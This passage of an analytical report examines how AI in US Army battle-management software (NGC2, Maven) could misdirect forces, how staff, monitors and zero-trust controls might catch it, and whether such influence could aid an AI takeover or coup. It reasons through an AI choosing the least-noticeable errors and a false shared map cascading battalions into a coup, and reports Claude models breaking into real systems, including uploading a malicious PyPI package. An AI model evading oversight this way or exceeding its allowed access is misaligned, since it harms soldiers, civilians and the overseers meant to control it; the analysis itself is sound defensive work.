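| Vincennes, 1988 | About seven minutes after take-off | USS Sides judged the aircraft civilian but did not report it | An attack, during a gun battle | Missed |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Weak links to other units; the aircraft's transponder had failed | Missiles, and a reliable system | Missed |
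| NORAD, 1979 | Minutes | Radar and satellite stations reported no launch | No other sign of an attack | Caught |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Minutes | Ground radars showed nothing, but could not yet see that far | A real attack would be much larger | Caught |
| Minab, 2026 | Several minutes for much of the target list; years to correct the record | An analyst's note and satellite images, which nobody used | A military site | Missed |

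An independent source seems to matter more than time for catching errors. Officers at NORAD had only minutes but could call the radar stations, while the Pentagon went seven years without correcting its record of the school in Minab. Time helps when people use it to check other sources. The Patriot crew might also have spared the Tornado just by waiting a little longer.

The source also has to reach the person who decides. Carlson and the analyst who noticed the changes in Minab were both right, but neither changed the outcome. This matters especially for battle management software because people who disagree with a shared picture may assume, as Carlson did, that someone with better equipment knows more.

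Experience helps when it includes the system's failures. Petrov knew that the Soviet satellites were unreliable, whereas the Patriot crew had learned to trust their equipment and had practised little on false alarms. But experience also creates expectations, so a crew that has spent months preparing for an Iranian air attack may see one in ambiguous data.

The consequences of being wrong probably also affect people's judgement. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery thought they could die if they waited, while Petrov knew that confirming a false alarm could help start a nuclear war. The Israeli participants were also most cautious when a strike might harm many civilians. If people check harder when a decision looks dangerous, they may check least when software proposes moving a fuel convoy or sending a drone down a different road. This is an inference, because none of the experiments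 tested such routine decisions. An AI without engagement authority would have most of its influence over decisions like these.

Rare errors are also hard to catch because most doubts turn out to be unfounded. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations and one is wrong. Even an officer who is very good at spotting errors, with a 90% chance of catching each one, would raise about 21 objections if they also mistakenly questioned 2% of the good recommendations. About 20 of those objections would be false alarms. After a few weeks, the officer's colleagues may lose patience and the officer may stop objecting.

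### Errors that an AI might choose

All of these cases involve honest errors, and the experiments used wrong advice chosen at random. The Vincennes crew mistook an airliner for a fighter, and Soviet satellites gave Petrov a false alarm, but nobody had designed either error to be convincing. A misaligned AI might choose errors that its users were unlikely to notice.

Staff could catch far fewer errors if an AI chose them deliberately than if they occurred at random. Suppose an AI could make ten errors that would serve its goal equally well, and staff would catch the most obvious one 95% of the time and the least obvious one 5% of the time, with an average of 50%. Staff would catch half of the errors if they occurred at random, but only one in twenty if the AI always picked the least obvious one. An experiment that measured the average would greatly overestimate how often staff would catch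 such an AI.

The AI would first have to know which error was least obvious. It might learn this from a record of past corrections, which battle management software could easily contain. But its predictions would be less reliable with new commanders and in new situations. Repeating errors would also add to the risk of being caught. If staff had an independent 5% chance of catching each error, they would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20. However, they might take it for an ordinary mistake, correct it and carry on.

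Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, worried in March that a rogue developer could poison a model to "trick you", according to Defense One (2026). Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an adversary who corrupts a model's training data can teach it subtly incorrect behaviour that is hard to detect afterwards. Both warnings concern tampering by humans, but staff would have the same trouble noticing the behaviour if the model had acquired it by accident.

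Some of the methods that caught accidental errors would work better than others against deliberate ones. Petrov asked whether the alarm made sense, but an AI that understood its users could produce a plausible false picture. The officers at NORAD compared their screens with reports from the stations, which worked even though the false attack was realistic. An AI could defeat this check only by altering the stations' reports too, or by persuading the officers not to call. Being told that a system has been tested is a weaker protection. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and users would hear the same about a misaligned AI that behaved well in tests.

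Kahn and colleagues could not test how often people notice missing information, because their participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. An attack in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post, shows how hard this can be. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that radar had not detected the drone and that a loudspeaker had announced the all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike. Some soldiers had warned beforehand that the port was poorly defended, but no alarm alerted them to the drone that morning, and many had taken off their helmets. The radar apparently just failed to detect the drone, but soldiers would have had no more warning if software had detected it and removed its track.

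## What stops a component that misbehaves, and what more could be done?

Ordinary cyber security can keep a misbehaving component away from data and machines it doesn't need for its job. The Army has added several protections of this kind to NGC2 since an alarming internal review in 2025. These protections do much less to stop a component that is allowed to give advice from giving bad advice. Checks against sources outside the shared software would help more, but they take staff time, and most are only partly in place.

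### The "very high risk" memo

On 5 September 2025, ten days before soldiers fired the first live shot with NGC2, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo on the prototype's security. Chiulli was the prototype's authorising official and chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports that Chiulli concluded an adversary might well gain lasting, undetectable access, and that the Army should therefore treat the system as "very high risk".

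Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted applications from other companies that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 possible flaws not yet assessed, many of which may have been trivial.

Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". The memo lists insiders as well as outside attackers among the threats, and an AI model inside the software is in roughly an insider's position. It is unclear whether programs had the same freedom as users. If they did, a misbehaving program could have read data far outside its job, and investigators would have had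 no log to consult afterwards.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement is consistent with the memo, because the code flaws that reporters described were in third-party applications and the access problem concerned the whole system.

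Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said in early October that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Army officials also said the fixes had let the first live-fire exercise go ahead on time, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

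The quick response is encouraging, but the public replies are vague about access and logging, and problems there are probably harder to fix than a flaw in one application. The Army does not appear to have published a follow-up review, so outsiders can't tell how much of this work was finished before the guns fired. In December 2025 Congress was considering a provision to hold back half of NGC2's development money until it had proof that the system worked, The Washington Times reported.

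### What the Army does now

By the summer of 2026 the Army was checking applications both before admitting them and while soldiers used them. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation of command and control, told Axios that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. Army leaders said they had excluded vendors that could not meet the security requirements.

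Army Cyber Command has assessed NGC2's defences alongside the exercises and passed its findings to the developers. One of its brigades has a method of searching for intruders already inside a network, then assessing the unit's readiness, and finally using a red team, a group that plays the attacker. MeriTalk's *Military Cyber Leaders Accelerate Zero Trust, Modernization Efforts* describes the method but not its use on NGC2.

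The best evidence that the safeguards have some effect is a small incident described to reporters at Capstone 6 by an officer of the 4th Infantry Division. In recent testing, monitoring tools had detected unusual behaviour from one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The officer did not say what the behaviour was or what the investigators found. It may have been a false alarm, though a tool that never raised false alarms would probably miss real problems too.

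Quarantine suits a system with more than 40 applications, because a division can do without one of them for a few hours. Quarantining the data layer is much less practical, because every application would lose access to its data. Automatic quarantine also adds a new shared component, the monitoring tool, which could switch off software that soldiers needed if it made a mistake or misbehaved itself.

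The Army is also trying to speed up its reviews. On 23 October 2026 it launched Project Gatekeeper, which lets companies upload software to an isolated environment where automatic tools scan it for flaws. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports that the Army expects this to take minutes, while some vendors used to wait six to eight months or longer. The Vanguard USA's *Army Project Gatekeeper aims to clear vendor code in minutes* reports that the Army had no standard process and that many programme offices waited for somebody else to approve unfamiliar code, so much of the old delay had little to do with careful checking.

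Chiulli, who wrote the 2025 memo, is now acting chief information officer and leads the project. Officials will still make the final decision on whether to accept each product's risk, according to MeriTalk's *Army's Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*. Ceder reported that nine more companies won contracts for NGC2 applications in October, so officials will have many of these decisions to make.

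Gatekeeper should be good at finding known kinds of flaw, such as an outdated component with a published weakness. It's less clear what Gatekeeper could reveal about an AI model, since a scan could find no flaws in the surrounding code and still not show what the model will recommend.

### Zero trust

Older networks mostly checked people at the edge, and machines inside tended to trust any user or program that had got in. Under zero trust, the network checks every request. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) traces this approach to the idea that an organisation should trust no person, system or service automatically, whether inside or outside its perimeter.

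Suppose a program that plans ammunition deliveries requests the positions of a brigade's guns from the data layer. An identity service first confirms which program sent the request. Software that controls access to the data then checks whether the program's role covers gun positions, and perhaps whether the computer it runs on has the latest updates. It grants or refuses that one request and logs the result. If the program then tries to change the label that marks a track as hostile, the checks run again, and the software should refuse. Administrators also divide the network into small segments so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the others.

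Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), wants similar checks between units. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) reports his view that a corps commander should be free to take risks with data inside the corps. Data leaving the corps for the wider secret-level network would have to pass through a security device, because Stanton won't let "a corps commander's dirty data" endanger everyone else. This could limit how far a fault spreads, but a wrong track in the correct format might still pass unless the device had some way to detect the error.

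The Pentagon has given itself until September 2027 to reach a basic "target" level of zero trust on its ordinary IT networks, and until 2032 to reach an advanced level. Weapons are further behind. UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons* reports that 2030 is the goal for starting to introduce zero trust on weapons systems and on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It is unclear which timetable applies to software that connects ordinary computers to howitzers.

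Progress in adopting zero trust is hard to judge from the published figures. A federal cyber security official said in November 2026 that 20 of 24 major defence IT programmes had begun to do so as of 2025, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. The figure may come from GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), which reviewed 24 business programmes and found that four had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline. If so, it shows only that the other 20 had plans, and only for business systems, not battle management. The official also said that agencies must now show that their zero trust tools reduce risk.

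The test results are better for DISA's own zero trust system, Thunderdome. It passed 152 exercises in April 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon's 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities* reports that it was running at more than 500 sites by June 2026. But zero trust depends on identifying who is making each request, and the Pentagon's identity system is weak. Mitchell's *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (2026) describes scattered directories and "severe latency" when users cross from one service's network to another's. In November DISA was still looking for a company to prototype a replacement, with less than a year to go.

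Even less public evidence is available about NGC2 and Maven, the systems that matter most here. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, has a chapter on the Army's older Command Post Computing Environment, but neither NGC2 nor Maven has its own chapter among the Army and department-wide programmes.

A breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, shows that zero trust does not keep everyone out. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had got in through a software flaw. Cybernews' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, which carries the Reuters report, adds that they reached the control plane, the part administrators use to run everything else. Cloud One already had a zero trust design, according to UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust*. It hosts a command-and-control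 application that combines air-defence radar data from across North America.

The Air Force has not confirmed the breach, and nobody has said publicly who was responsible or whether they took anything. *Air Force Cloud Breach Raises U.S. Security Concerns* (STL.News, 2026) reports that a source told the Associated Press that classified and mission-essential systems were unaffected. That may be true even though the intruders reached the control plane, because they may not have used all the access they had. As a precaution, administrators blocked updates to applications on the platform, so staff could not install fixes while companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws.

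### Why an AI component is a harder case than an intruder

Stanton drew a reassuring conclusion from a recent incident in which OpenAI models reportedly broke into a system at the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Stanton said the defences against an AI gaining access are the same whether or not anyone intended the break-in. This seems right for an AI outside the network that is trying to get in, but a model that is part of NGC2 or Maven already has valid credentials.

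Intruders usually have to do things that ordinary users don't, such as logging in from an unfamiliar computer or exploring parts of the network unrelated to their supposed job, and defenders can look for these signs. A planning model, however, reads the records it is supposed to read and makes recommendations when staff ask for them. If it recommended defending the wrong bridge, the log would show an authorised program doing its work, and nobody would notice a problem unless they knew the recommendation was bad.

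Responding is also harder. A headquarters can cancel a stolen password with little disruption, but if it removes a planning model during a battle, its staff must do the model's work by hand. A commander would want good evidence first, but might have only a few doubtful recommendations that could equally be ordinary errors.

Other standard protections have a similar limit. A digital signature is a good defence against tampering because it can prove that nobody has altered a model since its supplier released it. But it provides no evidence about goals the model acquired in training.

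Ordinary security still helps against a misaligned model. If the model can propose plans but cannot change tracks, send tasks or divert fuel, it has far fewer ways to influence the battle, and people can focus on checking its proposals.

### Limiting and recording what a component does

Narrow permissions have the most official support of any measure, since zero trust requires them and Chiulli criticised NGC2 for lacking them. Under such permissions, a planning model might be allowed to read unit positions and fuel levels but not edit them, and to draft tasks that only an officer's account can send. The Pentagon has partly introduced such rules for people, but the public documents don't show how tightly the rules restrict AI models in NGC2 or Maven.

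Access rules need constant upkeep because units and their jobs change. Stanton said that operating such a network is "non-trivial", and that expecting a combatant command to manage one without proper training is "a dream". Rules that are too strict may also prevent a unit from getting a report it urgently needs. The most useful AI tools are often those that combine data from all sources. A model that drafts a plan for a whole division has to read most of the division's data, and access rules can't ensure that the plan is good.

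Records of where data came from would make bad advice easier to trace. Lattice already lets people attach a source to a correction, and the Senate committee's draft defence bill would require such records for target selection. Suppose two reports describe the lorries near the western bridge as civilian. A good record might show that both came from the same drone video, so the second adds no evidence. In Minab, a clear date beside the images might have prompted someone to ask for newer ones.

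These records take up storage and bandwidth, which can be scarce on a battlefield radio link, and somebody has to read them. They also show who wrote an entry but not whether it is true. If software discards a detection, there may be no record to trace. A headquarters could reduce this problem by keeping a random sample of discarded detections and having an analyst review it, perhaps daily.

### Second opinions from machines and sensors

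Another option is to have a separate system check the recommendations that the first one makes. Palantir's new function for finding inconsistencies in target intelligence is already used this way, but it is part of the same product as the targeting tools it checks. The Pentagon's test office also plans to work with companies to build diagnostics into software-heavy systems so that problems show up early. This would let people outside the development team see how a system performs.

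A checker helps more when it is more independent of the software it checks. Suppose the software makes 100 bad recommendations, and the checker misses 10% of errors when it has good data of its own. If it always had such data, 10 bad recommendations would get through. But if 50 of the 100 came from wrong records that the checker also relied on, it would pass all 50 and miss five of the rest, so 55 would get through. A second system costs money, uses computing power, and requires staff to settle its disagreements with the first, so it is a poor investment if it relies on the same records.

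Organisations can be independent checkers too. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports a June 2026 GAO warning that the rush to field weapons could outpace the independent test office. An office that sees a system only after thousands of people depend on it will struggle to recommend switching it off.

Using different AI models for different functions would prevent one misaligned model from both producing the battlefield picture and proposing the options. The Pentagon already has several suppliers. In August 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which had started with Google's Gemini. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* quotes the aim of "eliminating vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. That aim is different from catching mistakes, and letting staff choose their favourite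 assistant doesn't ensure that a second model checks the first one's work.

Using models from different companies adds considerable work, because officials have to test and approve each model separately and staff have to learn how it behaves. The models may share ordinary mistakes, but they seem unlikely to acquire the same hidden goal by accident, so using several may protect more against a misaligned model than against ordinary mistakes.

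Independent sensors get around the problem of shared records, as they did at NORAD in 1979. American forces can still ask a radar crew, a pilot or a scout what they see, though they do this for ordinary military reasons, not specifically to guard against AI. NGC2 may gradually weaken this check, because it is meant to bring every sensor into the same data layer. To preserve the check, some radars and drones could keep a local display and a voice link that bypass the common software.

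This would use people and equipment that commanders would want elsewhere, and cover only part of the battlefield. It would probably make most sense for a few sensors that watch something critical, such as the approaches to an air base. Operators would also need to know that they should speak up, which the captain of the USS Sides did not do.

### Falling back on people, and practising with false data

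Staff need another way to work if the software fails or they stop trusting it. Jensen and Strohmeyer argue in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* that officers must be able to verify an AI's recommendations and take control if the networks fail. They also recommend hardened decision networks and better AI education. The whiteboard maps at Capstone 6 were a kind of fallback, but they weren't part of any general plan.

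The same researchers want smaller staffs, because small staffs with AI agents produce better options faster. This conflicts with their recommendation to keep a human backup. A targeting cell of 20 people can't do by voice and paper what 2,000 used to do, so without the software it would get much less done, not just work more slowly. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which is building agents for military planning, but the researchers still take the need for human backup seriously.

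Staff also need regular practice with voice and paper, which takes time from other training. They will switch to these methods only if they notice a problem, which is unlikely when the picture is only slightly wrong. A headquarters could therefore switch at fixed times. For example, every few days one cell could build its map from radio reports and compare it with the one on the screen. The comparison would take a few people several hours, but it would not depend on anyone suspecting a problem.

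Drills with false data would test whether staff notice errors. Trainers could remove some tracks, change some labels or insert a poor recommendation during an exercise, then count how many of these errors the staff caught. Army Cyber Command's red teams do something similar for intrusions. Public accounts of NGC2's exercises describe jamming and cyber assessments but no drill of this kind, and there seems to be no formal proposal to require one.

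Trainers could learn something from as few as 30 planted errors. If staff caught all of them, their true miss rate for such errors would probably be below 10%, because staff who missed one in ten would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time. The result would apply only to errors like the planted ones, and staff who expected a drill might be unusually alert, so trainers would have to mix easy errors with subtle ones and leave some tests unannounced.

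Drills could cause false alarms, as test data did at NORAD, so trainers would need to keep false data strictly separate from real operations. Frequent drills might also teach officers to distrust good information.

### The trade-off with speed

Army leaders tend to see delay as the greater danger. At the end of Capstone 6, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. They have a sound argument. A headquarters that takes twice as long to find an enemy battery may lose soldiers in the meantime, and those deaths are more certain than harm from a misaligned AI. Slow security reviews can also leave soldiers using old software with known flaws.

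Some of the conflict between speed and security comes from poor design. An early version of NGC2's tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Vendors then changed it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. This probably improved both speed and security, since people tend to work around logins that frustrate them.

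Checking targets might also take fewer people than it seems. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the war with Iran. If an extra reviewer spent five minutes on each, using sources outside Maven, the work would take about 28 hours a day, or three to four people on eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed ten or eleven people. A thorough review might take an hour per target, which would require more than 40 people on an average day. That is still far fewer than the number of staff Maven has saved. Most planned targets can wait an hour, but air-defence crews can't wait that long when a missile is heading for a ship, so they need the checking done beforehand.

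Routine decisions are too numerous for people to check each one. Suppose software assigns 5,000 drone flights, deliveries and radio frequencies a day, and reviewers check 100 of them at random. If 1% of the assignments are wrong and the reviewers can recognise a wrong one, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one on the first day and will almost certainly find one within a week. A small number of random checks can therefore catch an AI that steadily pushes forces in one direction, but would probably miss a single decisive error, which has only a 2% chance of being in the sample.

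Stanton thinks the military must also automate its own defences, because people can't keep up with attackers who use AI. Stanton argues this requires a standard architecture, since an automatic change to a complicated network could have unpredictable effects. Standardisation would make faults easier to find and quicker to fix, but it would remove the accidental protection that differences between systems provide.

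The Army has begun to test this kind of automation in Project Griffin, a $2.6 million pilot with Amazon Web Services and another company. The pilot is part of an effort to build an autonomous AI platform that helps defenders find and neutralise threats on Army networks. To be useful, agents that do this work will need permission to isolate computers and change settings quickly. A planning model needs much narrower permissions, so the agents would have to be among the most closely watched components on the network.

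## Would influence over tasking be enough for an AI takeover?

Influence over tasking alone would probably not be enough for an AI takeover, but it could help an AI that was also seeking power in other ways. An AI could misdirect one unit or disable part of a network with fairly little access and almost no help from people. But to command forces against their own government for long, it would need thousands of people to keep obeying it, or enough armed machines to replace them.

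Paul Christiano is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that humans make today, and people who want to stop them are as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. By this definition, neither a misdirected shell nor a month of bad advice to a headquarters is a takeover.

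### What the four outcomes would need

| Outcome | Access | Secrecy | Coordination between copies | Human obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One misdirected action | One record, score or task | Minutes or hours | None | One crew follows an order that looks normal |
| Paralysis of a force | A component that many units share, such as the identity service | Only until it begins | Little | None |
| Repeated steering over weeks | Lasting influence over plans, labels or supplies | Weeks | Copies have to push in the same direction | Many staff keep accepting plausible advice |
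| Lasting command of forces against their government | Orders, communications, supplies and access control across much of the force | Until the AI controls enough of the force | Extensive, across services and bases | Thousands of people follow openly disputed orders every day |

A single misdirected action is the easiest thing for an AI with influence over tasking to cause. Suppose a program that plans patrols sends a boat into waters that another country claims. The crew goes because the order looks like a usual patrol order, and the AI has no more influence once the boat is back in port. The result could still be terrible if the other country opened fire and a war followed. But the AI would have little control over the war's course, since two governments would be making their own decisions.

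Paralysing an army requires more access, but nobody has to believe or obey anything. As with the Starlink and CrowdStrike failures, though, everyone would notice at once and start repairing the damage. The AI could not use a paralysed army either, so it would gain only time, which would matter only if it were doing something else that the army would have stopped.

Steering orders over weeks needs much more secrecy than steering them for a day. Suppose an officer who sees a skewed order has a 1% chance each day of noticing and reporting it. If five officers see such an order on one day, there is about a 95% chance that nobody reports it. If 20 officers see such orders every day for 30 days, that chance falls to about 0.2%. The AI's real chances of avoiding a report would be better, because the calculation assumes that officers notice independently, while in practice they often rely on one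 another's judgement.

Copies of a model would also need some coordination. Even if they shared a goal, a copy in one headquarters might try to send forces east while a copy in another tried to send them west, unless they could communicate or the best direction was obvious to all of them.

The largest step is from steering forces to keeping command of them, because steering depends on orders looking ordinary. An order to surround parliament would look extraordinary however convincing the software's map was, and officers would soon learn from television and their families that the government had not given it. The AI would then need people who were willing to obey anyway.

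### Why some researchers think armies are vulnerable

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them if there were enough copies of it. He estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If that many copies wanted to disempower humanity, he wrote, "we've got a civilization-level problem".

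Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean killing people, enslaving them or containing them by force, and explicitly excludes subtle manipulation, so the argument is about the last of the four outcomes. It is relevant to battle management mainly because of the number of AIs involved. Human plotters cannot have a loyal assistant beside every staff officer in an army, but a single model might if the army had installed it in every headquarters, and its copies would not get tired or tell a spouse about the plot. However, hundreds of millions of AIs could also do many things that require no army, so Karnofsky's argument supports the possibility of takeover more than it supports this particular route.

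The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why an AI might want such influence in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Money, computers and protection from being switched off help with almost any goal, so an AI that plans well but has the wrong goals may seek power even if nobody intended it to. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

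| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
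| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These figures multiply to about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The fifth step is the one that battle management software could affect. The original estimate gave power-seeking that had already done enormous damage a 40% chance of ending in a takeover, presumably because people would resist it. If dependence on shared military software weakened that resistance and raised the chance to 60%, the total would go from about 5% to nearly 8%. The 60% is hypothetical, but it shows how a network could make a takeover more likely without being enough to cause one.

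People plotting a coup today have to win over soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that leaders could remove this obstacle by replacing their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. It also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties. For example, military robots could pass security tests and later take part in a coup.

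Much of this applies to an AI acting for itself, since a robot army with a hidden loyalty to a general would look much like one with a hidden goal of its own. Someone who used AI to seize power might also lose control of it, because they would have to trust it with weapons while getting rid of the people best placed to check it. But the main argument concerns forces in which machines have already replaced people, and the divisions that use NGC2 and Maven today still consist mostly of soldiers.

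The best-known detailed story of a takeover is the *AI 2027* scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, summarises it as a path to human-level AI by 2027 and a takeover by 2030. In the worse of its two endings, AI advisers in the United States and China encourage each government to build robots and weapons out of fear of the other. The AIs then arrange a false peace and, once they no longer need people, kill them with a biological weapon. The governments build an army and hand it over to the AIs, so no AI has to capture one from its commanders. Military advice matters a great deal in this story, but it is mostly advice about what to build rather than which battery should fire.

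Some of these researchers now think the danger could come soon. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. But most people who worry about AI think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

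### Could a false map start a coup?

*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview with Davidson, starts with how people stage coups without AI. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this in *Seizing Power* (2014), partly by interviewing participants in Ghana's coups. Singh argues that soldiers choose a side mainly by guessing which side other soldiers will choose, because few want to fight their comrades or end up on the losing side. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They often seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, which works partly because every officer who hears the broadcast knows that the others have heard it too.

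Governments can use the same method. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers and its radio station to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle went on the air from Paris and ordered soldiers not to obey the generals. Conscripts heard the speech on transistor radios, many units refused to cooperate with the revolt, and it collapsed within days.

A common operating picture is partly like a broadcast, because its users know that other people see the same map. If the map showed several brigades moving on the capital, an officer might reasonably conclude that a coup was under way and succeeding.

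For example, suppose there are twelve battalions around a capital. Two of their commanders would never join a coup. The other ten would join if they saw that enough battalions already had. The most willing needs to see two, the next needs three, and so on up to eleven. If the map is accurate, nobody joins, because even the most willing commander is waiting for two others. If it falsely shows the two loyal battalions as having joined, the most willing commander joins. The next then sees three battalions, and one by one all ten join.

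Correcting the two false symbols that moved ten battalions could reverse the process. Once the commanders learn that the symbols were false, each of the ten sees only nine others. The two who needed to see ten and eleven others go back to barracks, which leaves too few for the next two, and so on until nobody is left. In a real coup, officers who had already arrested a minister might feel unable to go back, so a correction within an hour would be much more effective than one after a day.

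The two loyal commanders would also be a problem for the AI, because they would see their own battalions on the wrong side of the map and tell everyone it was false. The AI could show them a different map, but officers who compared screens would then discover the trick. A false map is more persuasive when everyone sees the same one, but many people could then correct it.

Few soldiers would knowingly join a coup led by software, so the AI would need human allies to lead the coup or would have to make its orders look like lawful ones in an emergency. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's view that an AI could recruit allies and play people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was causing the problem or a government or company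 was abusing it.

A battalion commander who receives two contradictory orders could be just as confused. But on Singh's account, officers who can't tell who is winning have good reason to wait, so confusion would be more likely to keep troops in their barracks than to send them against the government. A false shared picture therefore seems more useful for slowing a government's response than for raising a rebel army.

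### Fuel, known superiors and exposure

The most basic objection is that people control everything an army runs on. An M1 Abrams tank can drive about 265 miles when fully fuelled, and less across country. Soldiers have to refuel it, load its ammunition and repair it, and they can also unplug a server. Data centres depend on people too. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (Shapira), the podcast host Prakash Narayanan argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, and that competition in this market will keep any one AI from taking control of the future. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at zero, even though he expects AI to start improving itself within a year.

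However, people can only withhold supplies from something they recognise as a threat. A driver who takes fuel to a battalion sees a valid request but not the reason for it. If an AI skews the requests, the driver works for it without knowing. The objection that an AI would depend on human supply workers is therefore weak if the AI secretly steers tasking, but strong if it openly rebels, because the drivers would then know which side they were supplying. The objection also gets weaker as machines take over more of the supply work.

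Another protection is that officers know their superiors. A colonel who received an astonishing order would call the general, and probably someone else who had seen the general that day. An AI could imitate the general's voice, but faking an in-person visit or a shared memory that nobody had written down would be much harder. Such checks would be quite reliable for an order to march on the capital, but officers would rarely make them for a routine order, such as moving a battery two miles.

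Units can also fight while disconnected, and an AI that lost contact with a brigade would lose most of its influence there, unless a copy was running on the brigade's own computers. This would make it harder for the AI to paralyze the whole force, and much harder to keep command of it. But a disconnected brigade also can't easily find out which of two governments is the real one, and might carry on with its last orders.

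Sceptics of takeover often argue that people will notice a failure and correct it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety at Redwood Research, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve relatively slowly during training and have so far brought smooth progress.

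Part of this argument has become weaker. According to Mother Jones, the evaluation group METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly with the help of AI. Faster development leaves less time to learn from each failure. The point about capital still holds, and it helps explain why an army could probably turn to more than one developer's model.

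Exposing the AI might also be slow to end its influence during a war, because a headquarters can't easily do without its planning software. The military kept using Claude against Iran even after the president had ordered agencies to stop. But suspicion alone would make commanders check the software's proposals, and an AI that openly tried to command forces would provoke a much stronger response.

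Christiano's own scenario depends on an early success growing before people can undo it. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI*, a Bulgarian report on the first lecture, describes an AI that takes control of one company, spreads through the internet to other organisations and recruits people to its side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds this plausible but thinks many people will doubt it, and lists several ways it could end well. For example, an AI that broke into a grading system to get a high score might stop once it had the score, or people might notice the break-in while it was still easy to fix. In an army, the equivalent would be a model that skewed reports only to look successful, which would be a serious fault but not the start of a takeover.

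### Would current models try?

The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each case the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as bad.

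The model Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. Its task was to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. It opened an account with PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

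Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran it from various points in the transcript and made this evidence clearer, the model became more likely to mention possible real harm, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It calls the other main problem recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

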